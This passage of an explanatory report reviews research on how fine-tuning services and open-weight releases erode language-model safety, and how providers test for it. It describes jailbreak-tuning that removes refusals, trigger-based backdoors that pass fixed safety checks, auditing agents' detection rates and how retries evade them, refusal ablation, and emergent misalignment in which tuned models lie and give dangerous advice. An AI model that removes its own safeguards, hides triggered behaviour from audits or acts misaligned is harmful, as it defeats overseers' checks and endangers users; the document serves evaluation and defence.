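5. The provider serves the tuned model through its API, where safety filters and account monitoring can still act on each request.

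Training looks for a change Δθ to the original weights θ that minimises

−Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(a<sub>i</sub> | s<sub>i</sub>, u<sub>i</sub>; θ + Δθ)

where s<sub>i</sub>, u<sub>i</sub> and a<sub>i</sub> are the system prompt, the user's message and the desired answer in example i. Nothing in this sum rewards the model for refusing a harmful request unless the customer's file happens to contain refusals.

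Most services keep costs down by fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the correction is the product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, these hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the original. The provider does not repeat its own, far more expensive safety training afterwards. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, points out that the provider is therefore assuming the model's refusals will survive fine-tuning.

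### Which models customers can still tune

Customers can rarely fine-tune a provider's newest models. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July it has also refused new jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* said customers could fine-tune only GPT-4.1 variants and the reasoning model o4-mini. On 14 January 2027, eight days after self-serve training ends, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their "mini" versions and every fine-tuned copy of these models.

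Amazon's cloud company, AWS, lists its own Nova 2 Lite, some older Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku as models that customers can fine-tune. Claude 3 Haiku is several generations behind Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, which the same platform offers without fine-tuning, according to AWS's *Models at a glance*.

Google still sells tuning of its Gemini models, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes evaluation after training as optional. Tuning at Google has also lagged behind new releases. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* describes a customer whose tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro was due to be retired in June 2026, but who could not yet tune any Gemini 3 model. Microsoft was still publishing advice for its own tuning service in April, using o4-mini as the example (Microsoft, 2026).

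Most of the published measurements therefore come from older models. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a newer model can't assume that those results apply to it.

### Harmful training data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made the problem widely known. For less than $0.20, the researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers. On 330 other harmful requests, the share of answers that received the worst possible harm score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. As far as they knew, even a set of 100 such examples did not trigger OpenAI's screening. GPT-4, their grader, gave all 100 the worst score, so better screening was possible. But neither GPT-4 nor the moderation tools they tried flagged a different set of ten examples with no openly harmful content, and training on that set raised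 the rate from 0% to 87.3%.

Providers have improved their screening since then. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, the institute behind the large prefill study, attacked newer services in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Their main experiments used 100 harmful examples and three passes over the data. Each job on a hosted model cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

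They scored the answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1 (as useful as possible). The strongest method scored close to 1 on every model. The plainest method scored only about 0.35 on GPT-4o, so a provider that tries one obvious hostile file may badly underestimate its exposure. Attacks that worked better as ordinary prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning, although this comparison has few data points. Testers could use cheap prompt tests to choose which hostile files are worth paying to fine-tune on.

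The attacks mostly left the models' abilities intact. Of the four OpenAI models tested on general knowledge, only GPT-4.1 mini did clearly worse after fine-tuning. In several cases newer models were more vulnerable than older ones. The attacks succeeded on OpenAI's and Amazon's services, which screened training data, and on Google's Vertex AI, which did not at the time.

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, that screening individual training examples is not enough to secure such a service.

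### Innocent data that weakens refusals

Customers can also remove refusals by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Dolly, a similar set, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. They suggest that the model may lose some of its safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it.

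In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same questions, one with the data sets' answers and the other with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers lowered the model's safety much less, so the cause seems to be new material more than the act of training.

The same researchers got the opposite result on a hosted service. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 14,624 harmless examples, for $17 with Alpaca and $38 with Dolly, and its rate of harmful answers fell. Two open-weight models fine-tuned on the same data became more harmful. OpenAI's training log recorded a safety evaluation, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that the company added protections during training or when serving the model, but an outsider can't tell which. This result is reassuring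 for that service's customers, but it is weak evidence about the model's weights and no evidence about other providers.

Fine-tuning can still accidentally damage the safety of newer open-weight models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), one pass through the Dolly dataset substantially raised three models' average harm scores, to between 0.20 and 0.30 out of 1. The training was fairly aggressive, so a customer who used gentler settings might see a smaller rise.

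#### When a rise in harm is a grading error

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that many earlier studies chose their training settings arbitrarily. A real customer keeps the version that does best at the task, so they did the same, using tasks with answers that software can check. They then put 1,840 harmful requests to each model. Some of their results:

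| Model and training task | Task accuracy, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, yes/no reading questions | 42.1% → 87.3% | 9.4% → 17.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, school mathematics | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data made some models safer and others less safe. The last row is misleading because, after training on multiple-choice questions, the model often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the grader labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Evaluators should check that a tuned model still writes sensible text before grading it automatically.

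After mathematics training, Llama 3.1 8B was slightly safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and slightly less safe on another. A customer who runs a single benchmark could therefore conclude that the training made the model safer or that it made it less safe, depending on the benchmark.

Protective training methods can also undo the improvement the customer paid for. SafeLoRA adjusts the change in weights after training to preserve safe behaviour. On Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for mathematics, the safest version gave harmful answers to 2.5% of requests, but its accuracy was 49.7%, barely above the untuned model's. Another version kept 67.8% accuracy with 3.2% harmful answers. Nearly any customer would prefer this second version, but a report that gave only harm rates would favour the first.

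### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one bad behaviour can change its unrelated behaviour too. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after training GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) says the tuned model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and its frequency depends heavily on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

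OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests in each of several subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in any one subject caused broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This makes screening harder, because a filter for violence or hate is not designed to reject a plausible but mistaken answer about brakes.

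It is less clear how common the effect is outside GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open-weight models on 5,400 coding examples, once with insecure code and once with secure code. Comparing the two versions separates misalignment caused by the insecure code from the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became consistently misaligned across repeated runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, so the risk for large hosted models may be greater than experiments on small ones suggest, though two models are weak evidence for a size threshold.

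They also found that the misalignment usually appeared late in training. Stopping earlier avoided it and kept an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. For GPT-4o, they instead cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 3% of its original value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance. A provider could build such settings into its service.

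#### Misalignment that standard questions miss

Misalignment can persist after a seemingly easier remedy, adding harmless data. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 200 harmless examples after the insecure code suppressed the misalignment completely. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that this kind of remedy works on the standard questions, but the misalignment came back when they changed the prompts to resemble the training data.

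In one experiment, researchers tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, misaligned answers to the standard questions were rare, at most 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%, even though the questions were the same and had nothing to do with programming. In another experiment, tuning on 10,000 ordinary chat examples after the insecure code did not remove the misalignment on prompts with this kind of cue.

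These setups are artificial, since few customers deliberately train on insecure code. But real training files can easily contain some bad examples among many good ones, and the cues that trigger the behaviour are then the ones present in the customer's product. A test of a tuned model should therefore include the customer's system prompt and some unrelated questions rewritten in the style and format of the training data.

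### Checks on the finished model

The test before serving is the provider's last chance to stop a bad model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured how well such a test can work. They used OpenAI's service to fine-tune eight models on hostile data and five on benign data. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an auditor, could read the training file, question the model before and after tuning, and adapt a standard safety test to anything suspicious it found. The auditor gave each model a risk score, and the researchers repeated every audit 20 times.

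The auditor caught 56.2% of the hostile cases at a 1% false-alarm rate when it had all its tools, but only 19.4% when it could only run the standard test on the tuned model. Many of the hostile models behaved well until someone used the trigger or code they had learned, so a simple comparison of behavior before and after tuning would have missed them.

However, the 56.2% figure is fragile. Only 100 audits were of innocent models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, the same tools caught just 6.2%. A smaller set of tools, without the data summaries or the ability to run code, looks more dependable because it caught 45.3% with no false alarms and 47.7% with one.

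Even the better figure would be hard to use alone. As with safety filters, most alarms would be false if hostile jobs are rare. If 10 in 10,000 jobs were hostile, the auditor would flag about 6 of them and 100 innocent jobs. An attacker can also try again. If each of five hostile jobs had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, at least one would escape detection 94% of the time (1 − 0.562<sup>5</sup>). Suspending an account after the first detection makes repeated attempts harder, which is a reason to count the account's whole history and not just the job.

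### What a useful result contains

A provider can't test every model its customers will make. It can run a few reference jobs through its own service and publish what happens:

- **Innocent-data runs.** Several ordinary data sets, at the service's default settings, show what a careless but honest customer should expect.
- **Hostile-data runs.** Testers should have a stated budget of examples, jobs, money and working hours, and should be free to change the file after a rejection.
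- **Scores before and after.** The requests, grader and system prompt must stay the same. Each job needs several repeats, since Fraser and colleagues saw harm rates from 0.73 to 0.82 for one small model when only the random seed of the training differed.
- **Each protection on and off.** The report should give the number of jobs that screening rejected, the number that the final check stopped, and the harm rate of the remaining models with and without the serving filters.
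- **Capability retained.** Accuracy on the training task shows whether the customer got what they paid for, and a general test shows whether a hostile model is still clever enough to be dangerous.

The 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo are old, but they can fill in a good part of such a report. Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, so the percentages convert easily into counts:

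| Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 18 (5.5%) | 105 (31.8%) |
| Alpaca and 500 safety examples | 18 (5.5%) | 65 (19.7%) |
| 10 harmful examples | 6 (1.8%) | 293 (88.8%) |
| 100 harmful examples | 6 (1.8%) | 303 (91.8%) |
| 100 harmful and 100 safety examples | 6 (1.8%) | 76 (23.0%) |
| Harmful examples tied to a trigger, and safety examples; tested without the trigger | 6 (1.8%) | 14 (4.2%) |
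| The same model, tested with the trigger | 6 (1.8%) | 209 (63.3%) |

The two starting rates differ because the tests used different system prompts, so each result should be compared with its own baseline. For Alpaca, the rate rose by 26 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points from the choice of requests. Variation between training runs would widen that margin.

The safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, helped in every case, and a provider could mix them into each customer's file. But after 100 harmful and 100 safety examples, the model still gave nearly 13 times as many harmful answers as it did before fine-tuning. The last two rows show that the final check can't rely on a fixed list of questions, because a provider that saw only the 4.2% result might well have approved the model.

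Serving filters could lower these figures, but only for the subjects they cover. Suppose a provider has perfect filters for two of the 11 categories. The filters could block at most 60 of the 293 harmful answers in the third row, which leaves 233, a rate of 71%. The provider would deserve credit for the filters if those two categories were the most dangerous, so the report should break the rate down by category.

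### Whose model it is

A fine-tuned model can fairly be called the customer's product, because the customer chose the data, knows what the model is for and decides who may use it. A general safety test may have little relevance to a model that sorts invoices. Closer supervision also reduces confidentiality, because screening requires the provider to inspect files that may contain trade secrets or personal data, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge.

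The argument is strongest for ordinary quality. The customer should test whether a tutoring model explains fractions well or suits the age of its users. The argument is much weaker when tuning makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that tuning can reduce safety, and a customer who does know can do little about it. Only the provider decides how to screen the training file, how to train, what to check afterwards and which filters to apply when serving the model. Unlike someone who tunes a downloaded model, the customer doesn't have the weights to examine.

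The customer's responsibility also cannot cover the hostile case, since an attacker will not report their own model and the harm falls on other people. Microsoft already screens the data and evaluates the tuned model itself, so a provider can take on this part of the work without taking over the customer's product. The provider should publish the reference runs and how well its screening performs, and give each customer the before-and-after results for their own model. The customer should then test that model with the system prompt and the kinds of requests it will receive in use.

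## Testing models released as open weights

A company that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to screen fine-tuning data, apply filters or cut off access, as it could with a fine-tuning service. Anyone who downloads the weights can also write the system prompt and modify the model.

A refusal score for the released model therefore describes only people who leave the model as they found it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models. On OpenAI's standard harmful requests, the larger one had harmless response rates of 96.7% to 100%, depending on the category. With known jailbreaks, the rates were 97.9% to 99.3%. OpenAI then gave a copy extra training that rewarded it for complying, and this copy refused almost nothing. (Prefill alone also got past the model's refusals in the tests by Struppek and colleagues.)

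OpenAI calls its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems around these models. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves those people a lot of work, and the system prompt, one of their simplest tools, is fairly weak. In one test, where a user tried to make the model say a phrase that the system prompt forbade, the larger gpt-oss model obeyed the system prompt 78% of the time, compared with 92% for OpenAI's hosted o4-mini.

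### Worst-case testing before release

In worst-case testing, the developer removes its model's refusals, trains it in a dangerous skill, gives it useful tools and measures what it can do. The developer has to do this before release, while the result can still change the decision.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which few attackers could match.

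They tested the model in two domains. For biology, they trained it to search the web as it worked and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges, with a terminal and a web browser. They compared the results in both domains with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. They also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

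The biology training greatly improved scores on some tests. The released model scored zero on long questions about biological threats because it refused them, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. On four internal tests, it beat o3 once, by one point, and trailed it on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

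The cybersecurity training barely helped. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early.

OpenAI concluded that an attacker could not bring gpt-oss-120b to the High level in either domain, and that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models. Three outside reviewers examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 and published its reasons for rejecting three that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

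Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models, so the comparison was uneven and probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. That error is on the cautious side. But the estimate of what gpt-oss itself could do may be too low, because the testers used simple tools and did not train the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier. Better software around the model might also fix failures such as poor time management, so a worst-case estimate can go out of date even though the weights never change.

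### How much capability refusals hide

Few developers can spend a million dollars on such a test. The Safety Gap Toolkit by Dombrowski and colleagues offers a cheaper estimate. It compares a model before and after someone removes its protections, using this measure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on a knowledge test × compliance with dangerous requests

The knowledge test consists of harmless multiple-choice questions related to weapons and hacking, so models rarely refuse them. A separate set of openly dangerous requests measures compliance. The researchers removed refusals in two ways. One was fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The other, refusal ablation, needs no training and edits the weights to suppress an internal signal that accompanies refusals. These are the biology results, with the last column calculated from the published rates:

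| Model | Accuracy, as released | Compliance: released / fine-tuned / ablated | Effective capability: released → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% / 58% / 67% | 0.01 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% / 70% / 85% | 0.02 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% / 73% / 98% | 0.00 → 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% / 78% / 99% | 0.15 → 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% / 80% / no usable version | 0.03 → 0.68 |
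| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51% | 74% / 51% / no usable version | 0.38 → 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 43% / 98% / 99% | 0.32 → 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 21% / 92% / 98% | 0.18 → 0.77 |

Except in the smallest Qwen model, accuracy hardly changed after fine-tuning stopped the refusals, so the refusal training had hidden the knowledge without removing it. A buyer who looked only at the Qwen models as released would think the smallest was about twice as dangerous as the largest, but after fine-tuning, the largest scored more than three times as high as the smallest.

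The measure is crude, partly because it gives credit for random guessing. A fully compliant model that knew nothing would still score 0.25 on a test with four choices. If guessing counted as zero, the fine-tuned Llama models' scores would rise from 0.25 at the smallest size to 0.64 at the largest, a steeper climb than the table shows. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product may also overstate the danger if models are worse at real dangerous requests than at harmless test questions.

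Testers should try removing refusals with both fine-tuning and ablation, because the two methods have different side effects. Fine-tuning lowered the smallest Llama model's score on trivia questions from 80% to 58%, while ablation left it about the same. Fine-tuning the 8B Llama model on 50 examples raised its compliance with dangerous biology requests from 0% to 74%, even though the examples contained only safe answers, many of them refusals.

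### Defences against tampering

Some researchers have tried to train refusals that survive such changes. *TamperBench* tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 small open-weight models, five of them with published defences. It searched 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model reached a harm score above 0.74 out of 1.

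Without the limit on lost ability, the search reduced Qwen3-8B's score on the knowledge test from 59% to 18%, which would make the model of little use to an attacker. Larger models were no harder to tamper with in a preliminary test, in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples.

TAR, one of the five defences, lowered the worst harm score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the defended model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended one. Most developers would not accept that loss for such a small gain.

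A weak test can make a defence look much better than it is. A tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a short attack with 2% harmful data. Under a full-strength attack, the defended model's score was at least 0.82. A report that claims a model resists tampering should therefore state the attacker's data, training steps and number of tries.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

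A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, and in some versions a small classifier then checked the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. Filtering with the classifier added less than 1% to the training computation.

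The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder of two biology tests, they did no better than chance. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, whereas earlier defences failed within several hundred steps. Che and colleagues had found that fine-tuning quickly restored knowledge that developers tried to remove after training, so it seems to matter a great deal whether the model ever learned it.

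This is the best evidence so far for a protection that stays in the weights, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors. The richer attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined could train for far longer. The models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project.

Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered the biology questions well. A second defence, circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, blocked these answers. No combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. An attacker who can easily find the right passage may not need the model much, although it could still save time in applying the information.

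Partially filtering training data may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, while o4-mini had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues found that the two models did about equally well on biology tests, possibly because the remaining documents were enough to teach most of the facts.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

It may be harder to filter out a skill than a set of facts. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, before publishing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

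| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new model would otherwise have gained, or about a sixth. Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which may explain why so much of the hacking skill remained. The released model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

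The results from *Deep Ignorance* probably don't tell us how durable this reduction is. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot filtered only that later stage, the base may already have learned a good deal about hacking. Moonshot could measure how durable the reduction is by fine-tuning the released model on hacking exercises and recording how much training it takes to get back to 90.5%. This test would be unusually informative because few developers have an unfiltered version to use as a target.

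### The argument over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Moonshot's filtering reduced this risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%, below a model that attackers could already download, while the unfiltered version would have scored above it. Moonshot says it filtered the model so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

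Withholding a model protects almost nobody if a stronger one is already public, and it can hurt defenders. Hall describes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* how an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he doubts restrictions on American developers would keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere.

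However, every release changes the baseline for the next one. If ten releases each raise the best open model's score by 3 points, each increase looks small, but together they raise it by 30. Wallace and colleagues make this point themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The baseline of existing open models changed while OpenAI was assessing gpt-oss. SecureBio compared the retrained model with DeepSeek R1 and generally found it more capable. After other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, though it would have looked like a bigger advance a few weeks earlier.

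Open models have since become far better at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and beat GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks as of June 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block work on exploits or attacks. In a simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The two agencies judged that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

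Closed models' lead has also shrunk. Import AI (2026) quotes the UK institute's estimate that recent open models match the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But a closed model is a poor baseline for marginal risk unless attackers can actually use it. In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as a stand-in for a jailbroken one. As filters on hosted models improve, such comparisons will increasingly overstate what attackers already have.

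Marginal risk is a reasonable guide to a single release but a bad rule for a whole industry, because every developer can pass the test while the total danger keeps rising. Developers should also decide in advance on a level of capability that they will not release, whatever their rivals have done. A company that keeps to such a limit may lose users to a less careful one without making anyone safer in the short run, which is one reason to apply the limit to all developers.

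### What a card for open weights should report

A card for an open-weight model should include:

- the results for the released weights, with the system prompt used and a clear label saying that they describe default behaviour;
- the results after testers remove the refusals, both with and without training, and how much general ability the model keeps;
- the results after training for each dangerous skill, with the attacker's assumed budget, data and tools;
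- the comparison models, the date of the comparison, and whether those models got the same training and tools;
- the kinds of material left out of training, and how much fine-tuning or supplied text restores the missing ability;
- the protections on the developer's own hosted version that other people will have to add for themselves;
- the results for likely uses that the developer did not intend.

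gpt-oss-safeguard is a useful example of the last item. OpenAI built these two open-weight models to label content according to a written policy and advises against using them as chatbots. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests them as chatbots anyway, because anyone who downloads them can use them that way.

On a difficult set of realistic conversations, the larger model gave unsafe answers in 13.6% of those involving an intention to self-harm, compared with 5.0% for the gpt-oss model it came from. The rate rose from 16.8% to 23.3% for threatening harassment and fell from 11.2% to 7.5% for personal data. OpenAI reports the share of answers that were not unsafe, and describes the declines in that share as minor. For self-harm intent, the share fell from 95.0% to 86.4%, which makes it easy to overlook that unsafe answers nearly tripled, an increase that would matter to a company considering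 the model as a chatbot.

OpenAI did not repeat the worst-case tests for these models. It relied on the gpt-oss results because the additional training included no extra biology or cybersecurity data. This inference is reasonable for dangerous skills, since learning to label content is unlikely to teach a model laboratory work, and OpenAI states it openly enough for readers to judge. The same inference would not hold for refusals, because the additional training changed them.

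## Presenting the results and what a single score hides

The simplest way for a provider to present results from several surfaces is to average them into one score, but the provider must then choose how much each surface counts. That choice can change which model looks safest.

### How the weights decide the ranking

Let r<sub>s</sub> be a model's harmless response rate on surface s, and let w<sub>s</sub> be that surface's weight, where the weights add up to 1. The overall score is Σ<sub>s</sub> w<sub>s</sub>r<sub>s</sub>.

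In Anthropic's tests for the Claude Opus 5 card, with safety filters off, Claude Sonnet 5 had a harmless response rate of 96.65% on the API and 99.20% on claude.ai. Claude Opus 4.8 had 97.46% and 98.79%. Opus 4.8 was therefore 0.81 points better on the API, and Sonnet 5 was 0.41 points better in the app. If the app has weight w, Sonnet 5 gets the higher overall score only when

0.41w > 0.81(1 − w), which means w > 0.81/1.22, or about 66%.

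Adding two more models from the same card gives these overall scores:

| Weight of the app | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.73% | 97.16% | 97.25% | 96.78% |
| 50% | 98.13% | 97.93% | 97.73% | 97.44% |
| 80% | 98.52% | 98.69% | 98.20% | 98.10% |

Sonnet 5 moves from third place to first without any change in its behaviour. The 66% threshold is also uncertain, because Anthropic gives margins of error of 0.07 to 0.15 points for the four rates behind it. If the errors are independent, the threshold could be between about 58% and 75%, so a provider that gives the app 70% of the weight can't say which of the two models is ahead.

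A provider could make a worse mistake by weighting each model by its own traffic. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 5 on both surfaces. But if 90% of Opus 4.8's use were on the API and 90% of Opus 5's were in the app, Opus 4.8 would average 97.6% and Opus 5 98.3%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Using the same weights for every model prevents it, because a model that scores higher on every surface also gets the higher average, whatever the weights.

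### Average harm and the weakest surface

A traffic-weighted average works for measuring harm to ordinary users, such as a person in distress who asks about self-harm. If n<sub>s</sub> harmful requests reach surface s and the model gives harmful answers to a fraction f<sub>s</sub> of them, the number of harmful answers is Σ<sub>s</sub> n<sub>s</sub>f<sub>s</sub>. Each surface's weight should therefore be its share of harmful requests, which can differ greatly from its share of all traffic.

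Suppose a provider's app gets 80% of its traffic and its API gets the rest, and 1 in 1,000 app requests is harmful, compared with 1 in 100 API requests. The app then receives only 29% of the harmful requests. Sonnet 5 would rank first if the scores were weighted by all traffic, but Opus 4.8 would rank first if they were weighted by harmful requests.

An average across surfaces is a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because attackers choose which surface to use. The figure that matters is max<sub>s∈R</sub> A<sub>s</sub>, the highest attack success rate A<sub>s</sub> on any surface s in the set R that an attacker can reach. Suppose attacks succeed on 20% of harmful requests through a provider's API, and the provider then launches three restricted chatbots with a 2% attack success rate. The simple average falls from 20% to 6.5%, but attackers can still use the API and succeed 20% of the time.

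Attackers differ in what they can reach, so a provider should publish one worst figure for surfaces open to anyone and another for surfaces open only to vetted users. The worst of several measured rates tends to be too high, because the surface with that rate may rank worst partly because of chance in the sample. If eight surfaces all had a true rate of 5% and testers tried 200 requests on each, the worst result would average about 7%. Testers should repeat the test on the worst surface with new requests and publish both results.

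An average can differ greatly from every result it summarizes. The next table shows the share of prompt injection attempts that succeeded in three kinds of product, with reasoning on and extra safeguards off. The last row is a simple average of Anthropic's figures.

| Kind of product | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% | 7.03% |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% | 7.14% |
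| Browser use | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| Average | 1.6% | 1.2% | 10.3% | 15.2% |

Mythos 5's average of 10.3% doesn't reflect its results on any of the three products. Sonnet 5 has the best average, but a company that wants an agent to operate a computer would do better with Opus 5. The average also combines different kinds of tests, since professional red-teamers wrote the browser attacks and an automated attacker produced the others.

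Adding protections can change which surface is weakest. Anthropic's "auto mode" checks both what a browser agent reads and what it tries to do. With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded against Mythos 5. In computer use, 0.46% of attack attempts still succeeded with that surface's probes on. Testers should compare surfaces with the protections that users actually have on each one.

Averaging over different tests causes the same problem. Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark combines five tests into a score out of 1. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists an average of 0.98 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.84 for xAI's Grok-4. On HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests and attacks, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Grok-4 only 0.40. Grok-4's other four scores were all at least 0.92, so the average made a serious weakness look modest.

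### The case for one score

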